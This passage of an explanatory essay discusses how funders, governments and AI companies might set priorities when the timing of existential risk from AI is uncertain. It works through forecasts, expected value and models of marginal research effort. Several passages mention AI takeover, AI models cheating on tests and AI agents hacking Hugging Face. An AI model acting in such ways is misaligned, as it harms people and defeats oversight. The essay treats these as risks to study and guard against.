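# How to set safety and moral priorities when nobody knows when existential risk from AI will arise

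## The decision and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) already causes harm. Fraudsters use it to clone voices, chatbots give unsafe medical advice, and some employers' screening software rejects applicants for reasons unrelated to the job. Many researchers also fear that more capable AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Nobody knows when that danger will arise, and some experts doubt that it ever will. People who fund, regulate or build AI still have to decide how much money, staff and attention to give each problem, even though the right answer depends partly on when the danger will arise.

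The date when existential risk from AI arises determines which of a funder's projects can finish in time. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that programme attributes the urgency partly to signs that AI may transform the world within a few years. The timing of AI progress can also affect funding for causes unrelated to AI. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its yearly commitment to the global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected more donors to arrive later. As a secondary reason, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) argues that if AI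 soon makes the world far richer, poor countries will need less aid, so the same amount of aid does more good now.

A government's tools are slower, because a law can take years to write and pass, and a new inspectorate needs staff who have yet to be trained. In late September 2026, Britain's minister for AI called on countries to "harden and build defenses" against AI risks, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. Three days later, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that the minister wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". A minister can hold both positions, but still has to choose a year by which the defences should be ready.

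In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects many ministers to act on whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Ord thinks waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events happen, when only blunt responses will be left.

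The value of an AI company's caution depends on when the danger will arise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 30 November 2026 that it would start pretraining its next model (the initial stage of training) in January instead of November. It wanted the time to improve security and alignment, meaning the fit between what an AI system does and what people intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. A six-week delay matters because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei pointed out in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In the same story, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified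 tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025, although smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of it. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This effort is well spent if the danger is two years away, but if it is twenty years away, Anthropic has given up part of its lead to protect a model that will be obsolete long before then.

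### What the words mean

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A takeover by AI systems that left everyone alive but never again let people decide anything important would be an existential catastrophe, while a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not be one if the survivors rebuilt. The exact definition is disputed. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the rival definitions and asks, among other things, whether to classify an event by its eventual outcome or by how humanity's prospects look at the time. The catastrophe also doesn't have to be a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture, a sudden and decisive blow from a superintelligent system, with one in which smaller social and ethical harms accumulate until they cross a critical threshold.

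Present harms are damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as fraud, discrimination, unsafe advice and lost work. For example, a bank's credit model might turn down reliable borrowers because of where they live. Writers often call such problems "near-term" and existential risk "long-term". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) objected that these labels conflate how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. These properties don't always go together. Today's algorithms might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, and an existential danger that arose in 2028 would be near-term, since "existential" describes the size of the damage and not its date.

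Transformative AI is AI able to change civilisation. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, reserved the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser regretted that most readers imagined something much smaller, and charted six measures of human power and well-being to show the scale he meant. On those charts, the industrial revolution has a far larger effect than the Black Death or either world war. Ord's essay for Forethought offers signs that are easier to check: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued aims that people did not intend), that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Transformative AI need not be dangerous, since it could double the pace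 of medical progress without hurting anyone. The year it arrives may therefore differ from the year an existential danger arises, but forecasters mostly estimate when transformative AI will arrive, and readers then treat that as the date of the danger.

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level. A hypothetical timeline might give transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2036 and 85% by 2070, with the remaining 15% for later or never. Real timelines differ by decades. Ord warns against reducing such a distribution to a single number, because people who hear "four years" will take it to mean three to five.

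Leverage is how much good a unit of work does if a given scenario turns out to be real. Suppose a team spends a year learning to catch current AI models when they cheat on tests. That work may do a great deal of good if the danger comes in 2028 from close descendants of those models, but very little if it comes in 2045 from machines built on other principles. Leverage also explains why people can talk past each other about dates. One person may stress the next few years because a transformation would matter most then, while another may stress the 2040s because they find those years more probable, and Ord thinks both can be right.

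Safety culture is the set of shared habits and attitudes that make an organisation give safety the attention its importance warrants. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in its review of the Chernobyl accident, and defined it fully in *Safety Culture* (1991). The group divided safety culture into a framework, for which managers are responsible, and the attitude of staff at all levels in working within that framework. By 2016 the agency's wording no longer mentioned nuclear plants, as the glossary entry in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) shows. In an AI company with a safety culture, an engineer who notices an odd test result the night before a launch might report it, and the manager who then has to postpone the launch might thank her. A written procedure for reporting odd results is only part of this, because people can follow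 a procedure mechanically. The advisory group also expected every organisation to reply that it already did everything the group described.

### Whether, when, and whether work helps

People who argue about AI danger may be uncertain whether it will arise at all, when it will arise, or whether anything done now would reduce it. They can easily cite evidence on one of these questions while disputing another. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who argued against the existential threat from superhuman AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon, which is evidence about when the danger might arise. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed that superintelligence was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really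 disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the problem today.

The distinction changes what a funder should do. One funder could be certain that the danger will arise in 2040 and still spend nothing on it in 2027, believing that nothing done so early would matter. Another could give the danger a 5% chance of ever arising and still fund heavily, because cheap work would halve the damage if it did. A forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability is not enough to make either decision.

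In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He founded a company on that belief, so his word is weak evidence that any particular precaution works. Still, if precautions can work, nobody can forecast the chance of catastrophe without also guessing how much people will do to prevent it. It is clearer to ask when AI will become capable of causing an existential catastrophe, and then to ask separately how much a given piece of work would lower the chance that one follows. From here on, "the danger arises" means only that AI becomes capable of causing such a catastrophe.

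### Expected value

The usual way to combine probabilities with stakes is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Ord applies it to writing a book about AI risk. A book needs about five years to have an effect, counting the time to write it, publish it and wait for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, and treats a book that comes out too late as worthless. Call the value of a book that comes out in time 100. Its expected value is then

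0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

An alternative to the book, not discussed in Ord's essay, would be a series of briefings that could be ready in a few months and would be worth 50 whatever happens later. The book still has the higher expected value, 80 against 50, despite a real chance that its author will have wasted five years. The briefings would be the better choice only if the chance of the book being too late rose above one half. The risk of finishing too late therefore lowers the value of slow work by an amount that depends on the timeline, but doesn't rule it out.

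If the one in five is a poor guess, the 80 calculated from it is unreliable too. Someone who hates the thought of wasting effort may not want to maximise expected value at all.

### A funder with $1 billion

One hypothetical case can illustrate the whole decision. A funder has $1 billion to spend on AI, starting in January 2027, and three possible uses for it.

The research option funds safety research on current systems, which produces results within about two years. The culture option funds efforts to build a safety culture in the organisations that make and oversee AI, and to train people to work there. These efforts take five years or more to produce benefits. The present-harms option funds work to reduce fraud, discrimination and other damage AI is doing now, which can do good whether or not an existential danger ever arises.

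The funder also considers three scenarios for when the danger arises.

| Scenario | The danger arises | Probability | What has had time to pay off by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | before 2030 | 30% | the research option, unless the danger comes before 2029 |
| Middle | 2030–2039 | 35% | the research option; the culture option from about 2032 |
| Late | 2040 or later, or never | 35% | both |

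All of these numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. They are not forecasts, and later steps will change them. The late scenario's 35% covers very different cases, including a danger in 2045, a danger in 2120 and no danger at all. If there is no danger, neither the research option nor the culture option reduces existential risk, whatever other good it does. Even if there is a danger, work completed before it arises may not help. Research on the models of 2027 will be finished by 2045, but it may no longer apply to anything, so the comparison also has to consider leverage.

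The decision assumes a fixed budget, so a dollar for one option is a dollar less for the others. That may not hold for AI work as a whole. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, described the funding for present and future problems as two growing pies that hardly overlap. The options also produce different kinds of good. The funder can measure the benefits of research and culture in basis points of existential risk. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so cutting a risk from 5% to 4.99% removes one. Fewer frauds and fairer loans can't be measured this way, so the funder will need some way to compare them with reductions in existential risk.

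The funder first estimates when existential risk from AI might arise, then judges what each kind of work would achieve in each scenario. Next, the funder chooses what to start early, with safety culture as the main case. The funder then compares present harms with existential risk, settles on a moral view and a decision rule, divides the money, and writes down what would change the division.

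## Estimating when the danger might arise

A funder who wants real probabilities for the early, middle and late scenarios will find that forecasters disagree by decades. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is on the slower side. It collects regular predictions from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026, its organisers asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance that most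 of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the funder has to multiply them by 0.8. The chance of AGI by 2039 is then about 20%, by 2050 about 40%, and by 2065 about 60%. AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date. (The products are approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.)

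The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist at some point in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

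### The evidence behind the 2027 forecast

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the group most. It is the source of the estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the company's data about models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

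To double the overall pace, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the company's methods use that power. If training compute grows at its usual rate, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these two inputs matter equally, so that

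rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

If experimental compute stays on trend, doubling this rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be speeding up researchers about tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speed-up. If better models keep speeding up the research that produces the next ones, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

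Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt this reading of them in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute, which Cotra's calculation assumes stayed on trend. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli also finds the staff polls implausible. If AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its AI models. When OpenAI put a similar choice to its own researchers, the median respondent was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest AI rather than return to an older model, GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up factor of only about 1.3.

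If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic may still be progressing twice as fast as before, but less of the acceleration would be self-reinforcing. The company would have to keep buying more computing power to sustain the acceleration.

The doubling is also uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica reports. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

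Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But benchmarks may exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. METR's time horizon, a common measure, is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

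A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the most likely outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### From milestones to danger

The funder needs to know when AI will become capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The panel and the AI Futures Project are forecasting two other events, which also differ from each other. Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean by a "timeline", including the time until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead.

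The danger could arise before AGI as the panel defines it. A system that was superb at hacking, persuasion and AI research would not count as AGI if it were a mediocre insurance broker, or if it cost ten times as much as a human. The panel's members would also need time to notice that AGI had arrived and to agree that it had.

The danger could also come well after AI has become superhuman at AI research. Tadepalli notes that many people with long timelines expect such a delay, because AI would still need data from other fields that AI research can't provide. METR's assessment has no bearing on how long that delay would be.

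A forecaster can estimate separately when a milestone will arrive and how soon the danger will follow. Suppose the funder sees a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2028 and, if it does, a 60% chance that AI becomes dangerous before 2030. The chance of reaching the danger early by this route is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, the figure in the funder's table. These inputs are also invented, but separating them helps show where people disagree. Someone who accepts the 50% but expects a long delay might put the second probability at 10%, which would lower the chance of the early scenario to 5%.

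A catastrophe might not follow as soon as AI can cause one. In May and June 2026, the panel's organisers asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They described one world in which progress is slow, leaving AI a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and another in which progress is so rapid that AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median experts' answers:

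| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |

Even with rapid progress, nine of the ten percentage points come after 2030. The experts apparently expect very capable AI to exist for decades before it kills a tenth of humanity, if it ever does. Some thought smaller disasters would prompt protective rules first. The median expert gives a 62% chance that, by 2050, a single event caused by AI will result in at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

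These percentages don't estimate existential risk, which doesn't depend on whether a tenth of humanity dies. The two rows also can't show exactly how much risk rapid progress adds, because a world with rapid progress may differ from one with slow progress in other ways, such as how fiercely companies compete.

### When disagreement should widen the range

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should leave everyone with "broad timelines", a wide spread of probability over possible dates. Someone with a narrow range has to assume that equally capable people who disagree with them rarely have the better judgment, when they should have it about half the time. Many individual experts also have broad distributions, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for short timelines. In the distribution Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's most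 likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. His threshold includes AI that could take over if misaligned, which makes it closer to the funder's question than AGI is. Together with the one-in-five chance he gives to the next five years, these figures imply very roughly 13% for the early scenario, 40% for the middle one and 47% for the late one. He wrote the essay before METR's assessment came out.

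How much a disagreement should widen the range depends on its cause. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the two groups were dating different milestones, which is no reason to widen the range. Some exists because the panel answered in the spring, while the AI Futures Project answered in November and had METR's evidence. The AI Futures Project therefore deserves more weight on the near term. The rest of the gap reflects disagreement about how AI progress works, such as whether superhuman AI research would quickly lead to superhuman ability in everything else. No evidence has settled that disagreement, and Ord's argument is strong on this point.

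Forecasters' records are another reason to trust one side more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. The panel's experts have had similar trouble. In spring 2026 they expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

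The boldest forecasters overestimated the pace of progress, though by less than others had underestimated it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this estimate to 75%. Company leaders were also slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that advances they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

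This record is a reason to trust forecasters who expect faster progress on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI could take over the world. Most forecasters, including Todd, underestimated how well AI would do on tests but correctly predicted that it would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

Agreement between forecasts can also mislead. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found it encouraging that three forecasting methods gave similar dates for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers. Less than three months later, METR's estimate was unexpected given their model. Several of the November forecasts agree because they draw on METR's report and the same staff surveys, so they don't independently confirm one another.

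### Combining two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters advise the funder. The fast forecaster gives the early, middle and late scenarios probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. The slow forecaster gives them 5%, 15% and 80%, which is close to the panel's forecast if the danger arrives at the same time as AGI.

The funder should average their probabilities rather than their dates. The midpoint between 2027 and 2050 falls in 2038, but someone torn between those two years has no special reason to expect 2038. Averaging the probabilities, as Ord suggests doing with three real experts, produces what is called a mixture. With equal weights, the early scenario has a probability of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%.

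| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast forecaster | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Slow forecaster | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Equal mixture | 42.5% | 12.5% | 45% |
| Geometric pool | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Funder's original figures | 30% | 35% | 35% |

The geometric pool, an alternative to the mixture, multiplies the two forecasters' probabilities for each scenario, takes the square root, and rescales the results to total 100%. This favours scenarios that neither forecaster thinks very unlikely, and it may suit people who each hold part of the evidence. But either forecaster can eliminate a scenario by giving it a probability of zero. A mixture is better when one forecaster probably has the right picture of AI progress but the funder can't tell which, and that is closer to the present case.

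The mixture differs from the funder's 30/35/35 mostly in the probability it gives the 2030s. Neither forecaster gives that decade more than 15%, so no weighting of their forecasts could produce 35%. If a third forecaster gave the scenarios 5%, 80% and 15%, an equal mixture of all three would be exactly 30/35/35. Ord's median of 2038 is some reason to take such a forecast seriously, so the funder keeps 30/35/35 for now and uses the two-forecaster mixture to check whether a decision would change.

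The weights can change with new evidence. Suppose that a year ago the fast forecaster had given a 60% chance that AI progress would double in speed, and the slow one 20%. If it did double, Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to that event. The weights become 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 75% and 25% after rescaling, and the mixture moves to about 61/11/28. Since the true speed-up at Anthropic may be well below two, a careful funder would make a smaller shift. Even after the full shift, the late scenario has a probability of more than a quarter.

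### Misusing the result

People often treat the median date as a deadline. If the equal mixture's probability for the 2030s is spread evenly across the decade, its median falls in about 2036, inside the least likely of the three scenarios. A ministry that planned for 2036 would be too late if the fast forecaster were right, and might have wound down its programme before the danger came if the slow one were. People who make this mistake typically schedule every project to finish just before the same year, and can't say what would happen if the danger came five years sooner. They also declare the forecasters refuted once the year has passed. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to add a note to their scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published it, and that their medians were later.

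Others pick the date that suits them, like the mayor in Ord's volcano example. A minister who would prefer not to legislate can cite the panel's 2050, and a company that wants to look far ahead of its rivals can cite 2027. A sign of this is that the forecast people cite always supports what their organisation was already doing. It also helps to ask whether they would still trust their favourite expert if that expert's median estimate moved by ten years.

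Waiting for certainty is harder to recognise because it can look like diligence. People can keep postponing a decision until the next study without saying what finding would be enough. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, for example, kept changing during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was then January 2030, with a 10% chance that such an AI would arrive after October 2070.

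## Comparing what work achieves in early and late scenarios

The most likely scenario isn't always the best one to work on. Suppose a grant would remove four basis points of existential risk if the danger arose before 2030, but only one if it arose in the 2030s. The funder's rough probabilities for these scenarios are 30% and 35%, so the early scenario adds 30% × 4 = 1.2 basis points to the grant's expected risk reduction, and the middle scenario adds 35% × 1 = 0.35. The early scenario is less likely, but it contributes more than three times as much because the grant would remove four times as much risk in it.

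There are few estimates of how much people can influence outcomes under different timelines. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney points out that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they can influence most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that many of the preparations it describes may not mature in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders predict. For the same reason, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says it wants developers to have an "anytime" approach to safety, which they could put in place if very capable AI came before 2030. But work that is ready in time can still achieve little, and its effect depends partly on how many other people are working on the same problem.

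### How much the next unit of work adds

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents two simple models of this effect. They compare work aimed at AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at AI that arrives "later", in 20 to 70 years. Both treat the difficulty of the safety problem as unknown.

Suppose that solving it will take somewhere between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, and that nobody can say more than that. One way to express such ignorance, which Cotton-Barratt set out in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, is to treat every doubling of effort within the range as equally likely to bring the solution. If x is the bottom of the range and y the top, the chance of having solved the problem after z researcher-years is

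log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x).

With these limits, each doubling of the work adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work. The chance that one extra unit of work turns failure into success is therefore proportional to 1/z. If others have put in 1,000 researcher-years by the time the solution is needed, ten more raise the chance of success by about 0.14 percentage points, compared with about 0.014 if others have put in 10,000.

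A late danger leaves other people more time to work on it, so one funder's contribution adds less. Cotton-Barratt also allows for the fact that today's work may be less relevant to one scenario than to the other, since it is hard to do useful research now on machines that are 40 years away. This gives

value of extra work ∝ probability of the scenario × relevance of today's work ÷ total effort before the deadline.

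To fill in the formula, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, eight for the probabilities and five for each of the other ratios.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total effort before the deadline, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Effort up to 2015, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1–10 |

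Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. These researchers thought AI was four or five times less likely to come soon than later, but by their estimates an extra unit of work on the soon scenario was about three times as valuable as one on the later scenario.

That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do. The growth model instead assumes that each piece of work attracts more, so total effort grows exponentially. Someone who raises the total by 1% today then keeps it 1% higher for as long as the growth lasts. With logarithmic returns, 1% more effort adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 1,000 researcher-years or 100,000, so the benefit doesn't depend on the date of the deadline. It depends on how much work is needed to add 1%, and therefore on how much people have already done. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 =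 0.66, which makes later work about 1.5 times as valuable as soon work.

Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He tentatively concluded that people might be investing too little in the soon scenario. This result is weak because the estimates vary so much. The 3.3 falls to about 0.12 if every ratio takes its least favourable value, and rises to 153 if they all take their most favourable. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. That assumption fails if, for example, people know a slow but certain method that takes 100,000 researcher-years, because effort then becomes more valuable as the total approaches that figure.

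The formula is still useful for checking claims that a final push will solve the problem. Someone sure that the solution takes 10,100 researcher-years, and that the world will supply 10,000, will think another 100 would solve the problem. If the difficulty could lie anywhere between 100 and 100,000, the same 100 researcher-years add about 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) worries that people working on AI risk overestimate their effect in this way. Cotton-Barratt replied that a single estimate can also make useful work look hopeless, if it puts the solution just out of reach.

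Some of the 2015 inputs are now badly out of date. The funder gives the early scenario nearly the same probability as the middle one, a ratio of 0.86. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. If it grew at that rate until 2029 and at 10% a year afterwards, the total work done by the end of 2039 would be about six times the total by the end of 2029. The model with fixed outside effort would then favour the early scenario over the middle one by about five to one, before any adjustment for relevance. New money could widen the gap. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes a boom in giving, and any of that money that reached AI safety after 2029 would add to the total effort only in the later scenarios.

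The growth model is harder to update, because doing so requires counting how much past work applies to each scenario. But the same article gives an example of why growth matters. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, one of the two main groups OpenAI brought in was Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving had already helped to start Redwood, which nobody could have founded and staffed within that month.

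### The future that the work protects

Cotton-Barratt's models compare chances of averting a catastrophe. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that funders should also ask how good the future would be if they succeeded. For work against an AI takeover,

value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

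Even without an AI takeover, a few people might use AI to seize power, or a war or an engineered pandemic might wreck civilisation. MacAskill and Taylor consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they estimate the chance of a near-best future by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. The first is the probability that control of nearly all the world's resources does not fall to fewer than 20 people, and the second is that no other global catastrophe intervenes. The third is that enough of the people with power have good values, and the fourth is that those people avoid locking in a mistake and manage to bargain with people who want something else. For 2027, Taylor's figures are 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21.

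| Value of the future without a takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The 2035 future is 1.29 times as valuable as the 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times on MacAskill's. Work aimed at 2027 would therefore have to cut takeover risk by 29% or 54% more, respectively, than work aimed at 2035 to be the better choice.

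Both authors think a sudden transition makes it easier for a small group to seize power. If the United States dominates AI, Taylor estimates the risk of a coup there at about 22% in the 2027 case, 10% in the 2035 case and 7% in the 2045 case. The value falls again by 2045 mainly because they expect China to be more likely to lead, and power to be more concentrated if it does. Readers who reject that political judgment have little reason to accept the drop. Taylor's last figure is also given as 0.14, but the four probabilities listed for 2045 multiply to 0.157. Using 0.157 would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75.

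MacAskill and Taylor don't put much weight on their numbers. They describe several as "illegible guesses", and say they could easily have ranked 2027 first had they made the estimates on another day. Before the exercise, they had expected the longest timelines to come out best. They care more about the general point that preventing a takeover achieves less if something else then ruins the future, and that point is sound. Correcting for this makes a small difference compared with the tenfold difference in total effort in Cotton-Barratt's inputs, but it could decide a close comparison.

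The size of the risk also affects leverage. Delaney describes two lines of reasoning that lead to opposite priorities. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may believe that most of the danger comes from AI arriving unusually soon, and so work on early scenarios. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain if AI comes soon may see real hope only in later scenarios. Both can follow from the assumption that work does the most good when catastrophe is about as likely as not. In a logistic model, where a given effort changes the odds of catastrophe by a fixed proportion, its effect on a risk of p is proportional to p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when the risk is 50% but 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, so the same work removes almost three times as much risk at 50%.

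MacAskill and Taylor give researchers and funders different advice. They think researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start now should probably focus on the shortest timelines, where people are scarcer than money. They advise funders to aim closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend effectively before the end of 2027, while new projects were still training their staff. A slower transition might also let funders pay for as many AIs that do research as well as humans as they could afford. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they tentatively favour timelines around 2045, since humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover in that case. Delaney thinks the reasons for acting on shorter timelines are somewhat stronger, and suggests that the safety community focus on roughly the 30th percentile of its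 timeline.

This advice is a reason for caution about the $1 billion research option in the running example. That sum is almost three times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. A skilled researcher's next two years may have very high leverage in the early scenario, but the funder can't hire a thousand such researchers at short notice.

### Weighting years by leverage

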